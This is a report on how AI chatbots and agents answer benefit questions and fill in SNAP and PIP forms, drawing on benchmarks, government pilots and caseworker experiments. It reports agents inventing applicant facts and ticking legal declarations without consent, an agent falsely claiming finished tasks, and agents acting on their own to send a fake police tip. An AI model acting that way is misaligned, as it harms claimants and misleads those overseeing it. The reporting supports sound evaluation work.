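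Suppose a woman who lives alone has a gross income of 140% of the federal poverty level and asks whether she can get SNAP. Under the basic federal tests, she does not qualify if she is 45 and has no disability, because her gross income is above the 130% limit. If she is 62, or has a disability that SNAP recognises, that limit does not apply. Only her income after deductions counts, and if her rent and medical bills bring it down to 95% of the poverty level, she passes the income test.

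A web search would probably turn up the 130% limit. This is a real rule, but it could lead the model to tell a 62-year-old who qualifies that she doesn't. Further searching would not reveal her age, so the model has to ask. If it listed every exception instead, she would still need help working out which one applied to her.

Part of the gain from conversation comes from Vals AI's test design. The opening question leaves out many relevant facts, so a model that can reply only once can't use them. Someone who gave her age, rent and medical bills in her first message would benefit less from follow-up questions. But claimants who don't know the rules don't know which facts to mention, so the test is probably realistic for those who most need help.

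Much older models had the same weakness. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, from two US research groups, the Digital Benefits Network and the Massive Data Institute, describes 2024 tests of ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The researchers sent single questions about SNAP and Medicaid and marked the replies out of five. Averages for each type of question ranged from 4.0 to 5.0 for relevance but only from 2.0 to 3.1 for completeness. The replies were least complete when the researchers asked in general terms who was eligible. The scores are dated, and neither of the two people who marked the replies was an expert in the states' policies, but the pattern resembles the low scores for single replies in 2026.

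Conversation can also help weaker models catch up. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.2% with neither aid, the lowest of the 12 models, but 54.3% with both. That was slightly higher than the score with both aids for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 34.7% with neither.

Web search helps with rules that are local or have changed since a model was trained, but more searching does not reliably improve answers. Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question and scored 56.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 19 and scored 68.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly worse with search than without it, perhaps because they relied on pages that were out of date or about another state.

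### Where the models go wrong

The SNAP experts who reviewed the results found that models struggled with local procedures, recent changes in the law and rules that interact.

Local procedures, such as how to replace a payment card or rearrange a missed interview, may vary by office, and states often don't publish them. A claimant who gets a procedure wrong may face a procedural denial. Vals AI expected models to do worse in states where counties run SNAP, but the median score was only slightly lower there (57.9%) than elsewhere (59.9%). The gap may be small because the county-run states include California and New York, which models have probably seen more text about. Those two states also supply a disproportionate share of the questions, while many others have only a handful.

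Models also did poorly on questions about the tighter rules for immigrants in a July 2025 federal law, but did better on questions about who is exempt from that law's new work requirements. Vals AI suspects that people had written much more online about the work requirements, which gave the models more to learn from.

When benefit rules interact, one mistake can make the whole answer wrong. A self-employed person who lives with relatives has to know who counts as part of the household, which costs reduce their income and what income limit their state applies. A mistake about the household changes the income limit, so the result can be wrong even if the arithmetic is right.

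The scores for individual topics are less informative than they look. Vals AI emphasises the gap of more than 40 points between the easiest topic, how long benefits last before renewal (86.1%), and the hardest, denials (41.2%), but these scores rest on only two and three questions respectively. Among the four topics with at least 20 questions, scores range only from 54.8% for income to 60.3% for payment cards. Models therefore seem to have moderate trouble with the most common topics, and there is too little evidence to say which of the rarer ones they handle worst. More evidence on denials would be especially useful, since claimants who are refused benefits may have only a limited time to appeal.

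In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact reported similar problems after putting 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current. Several also gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. This matters for disability benefits because Scotland has replaced Personal Independence Payment (PIP) with its own Adult Disability Payment. A new claimant in Glasgow who followed accurate instructions for claiming PIP would be applying to the UK government instead of the Scottish one.

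### Price and speed

Vals AI's October ranking also gives the cost of each test and the time the model spent working on it. The time includes the model's searches but not the waits for the client's replies.

| Model | Score | Cost per test | Working time per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.9% | $3.95 | 30 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.9% | $7.48 | 48 minutes |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 68.9% | $0.08 | 37 minutes |
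| Kimi K3 | 68.2% | $0.91 | 7 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% | $8.85 | 61 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.3% | $1.01 | 3 minutes |

Price is a poor guide to accuracy, since the most expensive model here scores lower than one that costs 8 cents. Opus 5 has the best score, eight points above MiMo V2.6 Pro, but costs nearly fifty times as much. For a charity or a government, even $4 is little compared with the roughly $1,300 a year that a new SNAP recipient received in the Pennsylvania experiment.

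Vals AI notes that many of the best-performing models are available only through paid subscriptions or pay-per-use access. People who need SNAP are unlikely to pay for a subscription, so they may get their answers from a weaker model without knowing it.

Speed may be the bigger obstacle to using the best models. Vals AI considers even 12 or 13 minutes per question impractical. That seems too strict when the alternative is an hour on hold, especially if the person can do something else while waiting. But they would have to come back after each follow-up question, which is hard for someone using a library computer or a limited data allowance. Chatbots that reply within seconds probably search and check less than the models did in these tests, so their answers may be less accurate than the ranking suggests.

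### Do some people get worse answers?

Vals AI reports scores by topic, stage of the claim and type of state, but not by the client's language or education. Its tests probably overstate how well models would serve people who find writing hard, because another AI model, GPT-5.5, plays the client. In the Missouri conversation, it replied to the first answer with a neat list of five follow-up topics, including whether checking the balance counts as using the card. It also kept almost perfectly to the facts it was given, whereas a real claimant may forget a payslip or misunderstand what "household" means.

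Some claimants would also find the model's replies hard to follow. The second had five numbered parts, with dates, phone numbers, exceptions and exceptions to the exceptions. A person with low literacy could receive this answer and still not know what to do, even if every criterion were met.

In 2024, Poole-Dayan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 science and general-knowledge questions, adding a short biography of the supposed user. The models tended to answer less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or weak English. Those models are now several generations old, and the questions were not about benefits. Real claimants also rarely provide a biography, though their spelling and grammar may give a model similar clues. Repeating the experiment with current models and benefit questions would be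 more informative than another overall ranking of models.

The evidence on language is also inconclusive. The Rutgers audit found more misunderstandings in Spanish, but it covered the states' own SNAP chatbots in 2025 or earlier. The best general-purpose models may now be much better at Spanish than those chatbots were.

Immigrants may be at a disadvantage whatever language they use. The 12 models averaged 51.7% on questions about citizenship and immigration status, compared with 58.4% overall. The lower average is based on only six questions, which Vals AI acknowledges is too few. If the gap is real, the people most likely to need help in another language also get worse answers about the rules that apply to them.

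### New York's MyCity chatbot

A chatbot that draws on a government's own guidance can avoid some of these problems but still give wrong answers, as New York City's did. In October 2023 the city launched its MyCity chatbot, which used Microsoft's AI to answer questions from business owners. The news site The Markup reported in March 2024 that the chatbot had told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers and had told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, both of which are illegal in New York.

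MyCity's wrong answers mostly put tenants and workers at risk, and they might never have used the chatbot. Benefit claimants can be harmed in the same way when a caseworker helping them gets a wrong answer. The models behind MyCity are long out of date, so its mistakes are poor evidence of how often an official chatbot would be wrong today.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's official chatbot, answers questions using only the guidance on GOV.UK, the central government website, and it links to the pages it used. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The Government Digital Service built the chatbot and ran two public pilots, which are described in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK phone app over four weeks.

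GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Subject experts and automated tools marked the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance. Many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of the question. The agency says that GOV.UK Chat is more accurate on government questions than widely used consumer chatbots, but it gives no figures for those chatbots in its summary of the pilots.

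The chatbot also leaves some questions unanswered, answering 88% of those within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of questions within its scope received an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). The other 21% are refusals and mistakes. A refusal is usually less harmful than a mistake because the person knows they still need to look elsewhere.

The 90% can't be compared directly with Vals AI's 77%. The British standard is stricter in one way, since an answer that covers most of the question can still fail. But the British questions were probably easier. They covered subjects such as tax and driving as well as benefits, and the answers only had to explain national guidance, whereas Vals AI's questions often depended on one person's circumstances and one state's rules.

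The agency reached a similar conclusion to Vals AI about follow-up questions. In the web pilot, some people got no answer because their questions were too ambiguous, so the developers enabled the chatbot to ask for clarification. However, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), GOV.UK Chat does not try to give advice, tells people not to share personal information and filters out any that they do. It could explain the PIP rules about fluctuating conditions, but not look up why someone's claim was late. Some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who could see their records, and the agency hopes eventually to pass such users on to staff in the right department.

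Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds, far less than in Vals AI's tests. In a survey, 73% of users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages appear to come from just 45 responses, so the true share who found it useful could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of users called a prototype useful in 2023. The improvement in accuracy has therefore not clearly changed what users think, perhaps because people who ask a question usually can't tell whether the answer is right.

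GOV.UK Chat became available in the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. In the seven weeks between, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, and benefits were among the three most popular subjects. The app had 563,000 registered users in May, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026), so only about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot.

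Many of the people who struggle with online forms can't use GOV.UK Chat yet, because they need a smartphone, the app and an online government account, and must opt in. The government plans to test ways of offering the chatbot on the GOV.UK website, and its launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), promises that helplines will stay open. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) says that the next improvement will help people with little or no experience of AI to ask their first question. For an 80-year-old who has the app, that could matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

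### America.gov

The US federal government launched its own chatbot, America.gov, on September 29, 2026. It is easier to access than the British one because people can use it on a website without an account or proof of identity. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot, and Google is helping power it*, reports that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, eligibility, forms and deadlines. People can ask questions aloud in English, Spanish or French, which should help some people who find typing difficult. They can also upload a PDF of an agency's letter and ask what it means.

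Reports of the launch of America.gov's chatbot gave no figures for accuracy or use, and a few days of testing by journalists can't supply them. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked it 37 questions about subjects such as vaccines and autism, but its answers are little evidence of whether it can explain a SNAP deduction. SNAP may be especially difficult for it because states run the programme and federal websites lack many of the details that other models get wrong.

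Test results may also go out of date quickly. Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert (2026), in *Trump touts America.gov, but its AI answers undercut many of his statements*, found that America.gov answered political questions at first but began refusing them while the president was still speaking at the launch event. These questions were not about benefit rules, but the episode shows that the site's operators can change its answers within hours.

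For now, America.gov can explain how to apply for a benefit but can't submit the application. The government plans to add forms, applications and renewals in 2027. Robles (2026), in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*, reports that the president signed an executive order requiring agencies to connect many of their services to the site. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, notes that the site launched without these connections and says it is unclear whether or when they will work as promised.

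## Can language models fill in the forms?

A chatbot can turn a claimant's rough notes into a clear answer for a form, as long as someone checks the result. Completing a whole application online is harder. In an informal test in 2026, two AI agents found the right SNAP websites and entered most of the applicant's details correctly, but they also made up facts and accepted legal terms on her behalf.

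### From rough notes to a PIP answer

The PIP2 form covers twelve everyday activities, such as washing and preparing food. For preparing food, someone who can cook a simple meal unaided scores no points, someone who can cook one only with a microwave scores two, someone who needs help or supervision scores four, and someone who can't prepare food at all scores eight. DWP must also consider whether the claimant can do the task safely, to an acceptable standard, as often as necessary and in a reasonable time. Many people are used to explaining their situation by naming their conditions, according to Disability Horizons' *Personal Independence Payment (PIP) Applications*, but on this form they have to describe the practical effects on each task.

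Take an invented claimant with arthritis who types: "Hands bad most mornings. Dropped a pan of pasta in Feb, burnt my foot. Daughter does the chopping. Some days OK." A good chatbot would ask about the gaps before writing anything. How many days a week are bad? What does she eat when her daughter is away? She replies that about five days in seven are bad, that her daughter also lifts the pans, and that she lives on toast when she is alone. The chatbot could then write:

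> On about five days a week I can't cook a simple meal safely without help. In February I dropped a pan of pasta and burnt my foot. My daughter now chops the food and lifts the pans. When she is away I eat toast. On the other two days I can cook for myself.

The five days matter because a difficulty counts only if it affects her on more than half the days in a year. The burn is evidence about safety, and her daughter's help suggests the four-point level. The follow-up questions probably helped more than the wording, because she hadn't written down how often she had bad days or what she did without her daughter.

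A chatbot can also help a claimant decide what to leave out of an answer. In *ChatGPT*, a discussion on the forum of the British advice website Benefits and Work, Ianeif2 describes filling earlier PIP forms with pages of handwriting and repeating the same points out of anxiety. Ianeif2 says ChatGPT made it clearer what each question was about and which details belonged elsewhere. Applicants had told DWP's researchers that they were unsure about both.

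Disability Horizons, which sells aids for disabled people, offers PIP Form Writer, a version of ChatGPT for this task. The claimant pastes in a question from the form, describes their difficulties, edits the tool's draft and copies it into the form. Its creator, Duncan Edwards, spent seven years helping people apply for benefits. The instructions suggest having the form open in one window and the tool in another, which would be awkward for someone who has only a phone.

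### How a draft can harm a claim

If the claimant had typed only "I have arthritis, answer the cooking question", the chatbot might have written that her condition "significantly impacts" her ability to prepare meals and causes pain and fatigue. That is true of many people with arthritis. DWP could not learn from it how often she has difficulty, whether she has had an accident or whether anyone helps her, so it would have very little to score. One member of the Benefits and Work forum started with a list of her conditions and was pleased with the templates ChatGPT produced for her to personalise. Someone who is exhausted or reads poorly might send the template without personalising it.

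A chatbot may also add difficulties that the claimant never mentioned. If she takes a medicine that can cause drowsiness, for example, the draft might say that she forgets pans on the hob. This could remind her of a real difficulty that earns points, but if it isn't true and she leaves it in, she will be making a false statement. In *Anyone used AI, Artificial Intelligence for applications?*, an earlier discussion on the same forum, Yumi says that AI can generate symptoms and side effects, and that some of its suggestions were true of a claimant who had not thought to mention them. A moderator replied that people might be tempted to include problems that affect others with their condition but not them.

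Having the chatbot ask "Do you ever forget that the hob is on?" would be safer than having it put the claim in a draft for her to delete. Disability Horizons states that its tool "cannot and does not invent information", but publishes no test results to support this. The tool runs on ChatGPT, and telling a language model not to invent things makes invention less likely but doesn't rule it out. A chatbot's reassurance can also make claims less accurate. After every answer, ChatGPT told Ianeif2 why the problems described were what an assessor would expect in someone of that age with that illness. A claimant with unusual symptoms might respond to such comments by describing more typical ones.

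Fluent writing can weaken a claim. The moderator who replied to Yumi warned that AI can give "a very false impression of a claimant's capabilities". PIP awards points for difficulty with reading and communicating, for example, and an assessor may doubt those difficulties after reading six pages of fluent text. Another forum member, who has ADHD and describes an "autistic way of speaking", used ChatGPT to organise a complaint that an assessor had mistaken articulate speech for general ability. Fluent writing could mislead an assessor in the same way. A claimant could reduce the risk by stating on the form that a chatbot wrote up her notes.

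A second moderator reported that a client had used the free version of ChatGPT to get a PIP decision changed, but the client might have succeeded without it. These accounts come from a few people who chose to post on a forum, so they can't show how often drafts help or harm.

DWP does not appear to have said publicly whether claimants may use AI to write their answers. Its *Artificial intelligence security policy* covers AI tools used for official DWP business, not for making claims. When Ianeif2 asked whether assessors object to ChatGPT, a moderator answered that help from AI is no different from help from a charity, a doctor or a friend, because the decision depends on whether the claimant meets the criteria. The moderator's answer seems sensible, but it is not an official ruling.

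### Do AI-written complaints succeed more often?

There seems to be no study of whether drafting tools help people win benefits. The closest evidence comes from the US database of complaints about financial companies that Liang and colleagues also used. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) ran 1.13 million complaints sent between March 2015 and March 2024 through an AI detector and compared those that scored at least 99% with those that scored 5% or less. After ChatGPT's release, companies gave some form of relief, financial or otherwise, in 49.3% of the cases that were probably written with AI and 39.9% of those that probably were not.

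That gap of 9.4 points could simply mean that people who use AI have different complaints. To deal with this, the researchers first predicted each person's use of AI from two facts about their zip code: how many households had internet access, and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. In simplified form, they then fitted:

chance of relief = a × (AI used) + b × (AI use that the prediction missed) + other terms

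The other terms adjust for the month, the state, the type of complaint, the income and education of the area, and the content of the text. The b term is meant to account for personal traits that affect both the use of AI and the chance of success. The a term is the effect of using AI, estimated at 6.9 percentage points, plus or minus two. The estimate of b was slightly negative, which suggests that the people who used AI would otherwise have done a little worse than similar people who didn't.

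These findings depend on the assumption that internet access and language affect relief only through the use of AI. Shin and colleagues checked 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found that neither internet access nor language in a zip code predicted who got relief. This makes the assumption more plausible, though something else about these areas may have changed after 2022. The researchers also acknowledge that AI may lead people to complain who otherwise wouldn't have, and that their cases may differ from the rest.

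Their experiments avoid these problems. The researchers took 20 real complaints and had ChatGPT rewrite each one to be clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. They then asked 301 people to imagine handling the complaints and to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer compensation. The edited versions scored 0.31 points higher on average. Among 303 graduates who had worked in finance, the gain was 0.32. In a third experiment, which used new complaints and edited versions no longer than the originals, it was 0.17.

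ChatGPT's editing raised ratings of complaints by a third of a point on a seven-point scale. When people rated real complaints in a pilot study, those that had won money scored only 0.53 points higher than those that had not. The editing therefore raised ratings by more than half the difference between successful and unsuccessful complaints, or by about a third of it when length stayed the same.

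This evidence applies only partly to benefits. A company can offer a refund out of goodwill, but a benefits official has to apply set rules and often asks for proof, so better writing won't make a SNAP applicant eligible if their income is over the limit. A PIP claim is more like a complaint because the claimant's written account matters a great deal, but the claimant usually has to give the same account later at an assessment, without the chatbot. On the other hand, the experiments kept the facts constant, so they don't measure what may be a drafting tool's greatest benefit, drawing out facts the claimant would have forgotten. The advantage of polished writing may also shrink as more people use AI and officials get used to reading it.

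### Two agents apply for SNAP

In mid-2025, agents were very poor at filling in forms. No agent completed more than 3.9% of the fields in the hardest task of *FormGym* (2025), a test that involved copying information from one document to another. They had particular trouble putting text in the right place.

Less than a year later, Propel, which makes an app for people who receive SNAP, published *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* on 27 April 2026. Its staff asked ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork to fill in applications on the real benefit websites for California and Florida, but not to submit them. The fictional applicant, "Jane Smith", had about the simplest circumstances possible. She was single, lived alone, had no income, and paid $1,000 a month in rent from $5,000 of savings.

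Both agents found the right website and programme, even though the request said "food stamps", a phrase neither site uses. They entered most of the nine facts about Jane correctly and worked out her zip code. Some of their other actions could have caused real trouble.

| Part of the application | ChatGPT Agent | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number with one digit too many | Dropped the last digit without noticing the error | Noticed the error but dropped the last digit anyway |
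| Marital status | Entered it correctly | Contradicted the statement that she was single |
| Social Security number, which Jane had not given | Wrote that she had none and would supply it later | Stated that she had applied for one |
| Bank statement | Uploaded it without comparing the balance | Could not upload it but noticed that the balance did not match |
| Confirmation that she had read the legal terms | Ticked it | Ticked it |

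The wrong phone number might be the most damaging of these mistakes. If the office couldn't reach Jane to arrange her interview, it might deny her application on procedural grounds. Both agents also chose paperless communication without asking, so someone who rarely checks email could miss a deadline.

Neither agent completed an application within an hour without help. ChatGPT Agent clicked in the wrong places and kept repeating the same steps. Claude Cowork got stuck on a drop-down menu on Florida's site and tried to get past it by running its own code. This froze the page, and the testers had to start again. For comparison, telephone helpers in the Pennsylvania experiment spent an average of 47 minutes with each caller who applied.

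Propel calls this an exploratory test rather than a proper evaluation. It covered two products, two states and one imaginary applicant, and it used the most expensive subscriptions, which few people on SNAP would have. An application for a household with irregular wages and a lodger would have been much harder. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several stronger models since April, which may not make the same mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of newer agents on benefit applications.

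Results from other kinds of form are mixed. In one example from *Fara-1.5* (2026), an agent reached a required question that the user had not answered, asked what to write, entered the reply word for word and submitted the form as instructed. The agents should have done the same with Jane's Social Security number, but this is only one example, and the developers chose it. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on imitation shopping, travel and document sites that recorded every action. In the worst case, an agent reported that it had finished all its tasks but had met the conditions for only 59% of them. A claimant who trusted such a report might wait weeks for a decision on an application that was never submitted.

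Voice agents could help people who can't read or type. *FormBharo* (2026) describes one designed for rural India, which completes a health programme's enrolment form through spoken conversation. The researchers tested it with recordings of paid Hindi speakers reading scripts, not with real users. They warn that a wrongly recorded answer could delay or deny care, and want a step for confirming important details in place before the agent is widely used.

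### Nava's assistant and its human reviewer

A caseworker using Nava's form-filling assistant checks and corrects its work before submitting the form. The assistant looks up the client in the organisation's records and opens the benefit website in a browser running on a remote server. Before it starts typing, it scans the form and lists any missing information, so that the caseworker can ask the client for it at once. It then fills in the fields while the caseworker watches. According to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026), the assistant marks each field it has completed and explains why it chose that information.

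A form with many fields needs review by a caseworker even if the agent is very accurate. Suppose a form has 100 fields and the agent has an independent 98% chance of getting each one right. It will make two mistakes per form on average, and only 13% of its applications will have no errors. If a caseworker catches nine mistakes in ten, that share rises to 82%.

A real caseworker may not catch that many. Jane's shortened phone number had ten digits and would have looked normal to anyone who didn't compare it with the original. People also tend to trust software that is usually right, and in a trial of a chatbot for caseworkers, wrong suggestions made the caseworkers' answers less accurate. The marks on the fields should help, and so should having the client there, because the caseworker can read out the phone number and ask if it is correct.

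Nava tested the assistant with 20 staff of the Riverside County Children and Families Commission in California between February and June 2026. Google provided funding, and the technology nonprofit Amplifi was a partner. One staff member told Route Fifty that not having to fill in every section by hand left more time to talk with clients. Staff complained that seeing the agent's work on screen distracted them during conversations, so Nava hid most of it unless they asked to see it.

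Nava Labs (2026), the division that built the assistant, announced that caseworkers had used it to fill in applications with real families, and presented the results online on 27 August. It does not appear to have published figures for time saved, mistakes made or benefits awarded. The pilot therefore shows that caseworkers can use such a tool in real meetings, but not that the tool helps more people get benefits.

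Digital Government Hub's *AI Agents for Streamlining Safety Net Applications* reports that the project team originally wanted an assistant that could monitor an application's progress as well as fill in the form. Monitoring might prevent some procedural denials, since many happen because the applicant misses a step after submitting the form.

### Who answers for a false statement?

The claimant is usually responsible for a false statement on a form, even if an AI agent typed it. A SNAP applicant in the US signs under penalty of perjury. The penalties for fraud apply only to intentional false statements, but a household generally has to repay any excess benefit even if the mistake was honest. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions can likewise recover Personal Independence Payment that it overpaid because of an innocent misstatement. An applicant whose agent ticked the declaration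 without showing it to her might have a good defence against a fraud charge, but she could still end up in debt.

Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* compares agents with three kinds of human helper in the United States. Assisters, such as SNAP outreach workers, explain programmes and help prepare applications but have no legal liability. Preparers, such as paid tax preparers, are accountable for what they submit. Representatives act in the applicant's place and take on the legal risk. An AI agent can't be liable under current US law, so Propel argues that it should only assist. By the same reasoning, a charity worker who reviews an agent's work makes mistakes less likely but does not take over the client's legal responsibility.

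Propel is drafting a voluntary standard for AI agents that fill in forms. Agents would never sign or tick a legal declaration unless the user had seen the full text. Users could review any answer that might affect their eligibility or the amount they receive, and applications would state that AI had helped. These rules would have prevented several of the failures in Propel's test. But a person with low literacy may get little from seeing the full declaration, so the agent should probably also read it aloud and explain it in plain language.

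In 2015 Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, began faxing SNAP applications for its users and named itself as their authorised representative without agreeing this with the government. States received applications filled with only symbols and special characters, and the federal agency had to issue emergency guidance. Intuit soon shut the service down, and according to Propel it left "countless families in the dark".

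### Logins, identity checks and bot blocking

An agent is much less useful for logins and identity checks than for typing. To sign in, it needs the claimant's password and any code the site sends to her phone. Otherwise, she has to sign in herself and then hand over control. Someone who can't log in alone may therefore still need a person's help before an agent can start.

Governments have good reasons for these checks. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that agents created by Anthropic, "acting on their own", filled out visa applications on a US government website and sent a fake tip about a murder to the police. A website that can't distinguish such an agent from one helping a disabled claimant may block both.

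Government websites can block AI agents unintentionally, through unstable web addresses or pages that load their content in unusual ways, and governments can fix these faults. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026) tested how well AI could describe and reach public services in 166 countries. Chatbots answered questions about 20 services, and agents tried to find the official page for getting a birth certificate, or a passport if that failed. In every country, the score for describing services was higher than the average score for reaching them, and the gap was no smaller in richer countries. The two scores measure different things, so the size of the gap means little. The agents did not have to complete an application, and they used models from early 2026 or before.

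When a site blocks an agent, the user may learn only that the task did not finish, according to Jordan and colleagues. She then can't tell whether to try again, sign in herself or phone the office, and a deadline may be approaching.

Australian officials expect people to eventually use their own AI agents for tax and benefits, but say government services are far from ready. In Information Age's *Can you do my tax?* (2026), Jonathon Thorpe, deputy head of the agency that pays Australian benefits, says the first problem is proof of identity, because there is no system yet for showing whom a citizen's agent represents. He also asks what the government's responsibility would be if someone set up an agent without suitable limits and it did something the person had not intended.

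## What happens when advisers use the models?

Advisers who use a language model can pass its help on to people who will never use one. In the most informative experiment so far, a chatbot's suggestions helped caseworkers answer far more of the hard questions about SNAP correctly. But the caseworkers also copied its mistakes and worked no faster. No study appears to have measured whether clients received more benefits.

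Older and poorer people, who use AI least, have the most to gain when advisers use the models. In AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), a poll of 3,014 UK adults, only 11% of those aged 65 and over had used an AI tool for advice on a problem such as money, benefits or housing.

### 125 caseworkers and 45 hard questions

For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, and the researchers asked them not to use Google or a chatbot of their own.

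The researchers made the questions deliberately hard by basing them on federal records of the mistakes that government officials make in SNAP cases, such as misapplying a deduction. They used GPT-4 to draft the questions, and at least two experts in checking SNAP cases confirmed each answer. In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from her income. She can do this only if she is 60 or over or has a disability.

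Thirty-one caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers had collected right and wrong suggestions in advance from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and they decided how many of each a caseworker would see. One caseworker's chatbot was right on 24 of the 45 questions (53%), while another's was right on all 45. The results depend on how often a chatbot is right, not on which model it runs, so they are still useful now that GPT-4o is out of date.

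| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Questions they answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Guessing would have produced a score of 20% to 25%. Caseworkers who saw suggestions averaged 70% overall, partly because the researchers showed more than half of them a nearly perfect chatbot. Even the worst chatbots helped a little, because they were right about as often as the caseworkers were on their own.

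The gain over normal practice is probably smaller than these figures suggest. In an office, a caseworker who doesn't know a rule can look it up, so 49% understates what caseworkers achieve without AI.

### When the suggestion is wrong

For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a correct and an incorrect suggestion to show caseworkers. Caseworkers without help got 38% of these questions right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, while an incorrect one lowered it by about 18 points. Incorrect suggestions reduced accuracy most on the questions that caseworkers would normally have got right.

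| Difficulty | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | How often a chatbot must be right to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 82% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 16% |

The last column follows from the others. On an easy question, a right suggestion raises accuracy by 10 points and a wrong one lowers it by 45. If the chatbot is right with probability p, it raises accuracy on average only when 10p is greater than 45(1 − p), so p must be above 82%. On a hard question, a chatbot that is usually wrong can still help, because the caseworker was unlikely to answer correctly without it.

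The figures for easy questions are rough, because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The researchers also picked the most plausible wrong suggestions, which may have made the errors harder to spot. Still, caseworkers reported that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. The questions they usually get are probably easier for them, so a chatbot would have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers it could change for the worse, although it may also make fewer mistakes on those questions.

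### Why accuracy levelled off

Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 76%, though they would have scored close to 100% if they had copied every suggestion. They must have rejected roughly a quarter of the correct suggestions. On hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were always right scored only 65%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

The likely cause is that caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of suggestions, and this share did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. As a result, they followed too many wrong suggestions and too few correct ones.

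Encouraging caseworkers to trust the chatbot more would make them less likely to reject its correct advice but more likely to accept its incorrect advice. In this experiment, caseworkers who thought highly of their chatbot scored higher, whatever its actual quality. The same would not be true of experts who knew more than the chatbot.

How sharply accuracy levels off is less certain than the shortfall at the top. Only 17 caseworkers saw chatbots that were 80–93% accurate. Their own accuracy was 73%, compared with 76% for caseworkers who saw more accurate chatbots, but with so few people in the group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −4 to 10 points.

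Gosciak and colleagues propose showing the exact policy text beside each suggestion so that caseworkers can check the suggestion, and are testing whether this improves accuracy. The text would help only people with the time and attention to read it, and 37% of the participants failed a question that tested whether they were reading carefully. Warnings that a chatbot makes mistakes are easier to add, but they may also put people off its correct answers.

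### Time, and the missing evidence on take-up

Caseworkers typically took 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without. The experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot would save time at work. A caseworker using one would also have to type the question, which she didn't have to do in the experiment. But without one, she would often have to search a policy manual, which surely takes longer than 38 seconds.

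The study also provides no evidence about take-up, because its clients were imaginary and none of them applied for anything. The researchers point out that there are many other steps between a correct answer and a new SNAP recipient. The correct answer may be that the client doesn't qualify, or the client may already receive SNAP and want to know what income to report. Castell and colleagues' French meetings seem to have worked mainly by making it easier to apply, and a caseworker who knows more rules does not necessarily help more clients finish their applications.

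### Nava's chatbot in daily use

Nava also piloted the chatbot that had inspired the experiment. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports on the 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. The chatbot was built into Benefit Navigator, a website that caseworkers already used to check which benefits a client might get. It drew only on sources that Nava had approved, and linked to them.

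About 65% of the caseworkers who had access used the chatbot, and they sent an average of 14 questions each, or about one a week. Use fell over time. It was higher at organisations that see many new clients quickly than at those that work with the same families for months.

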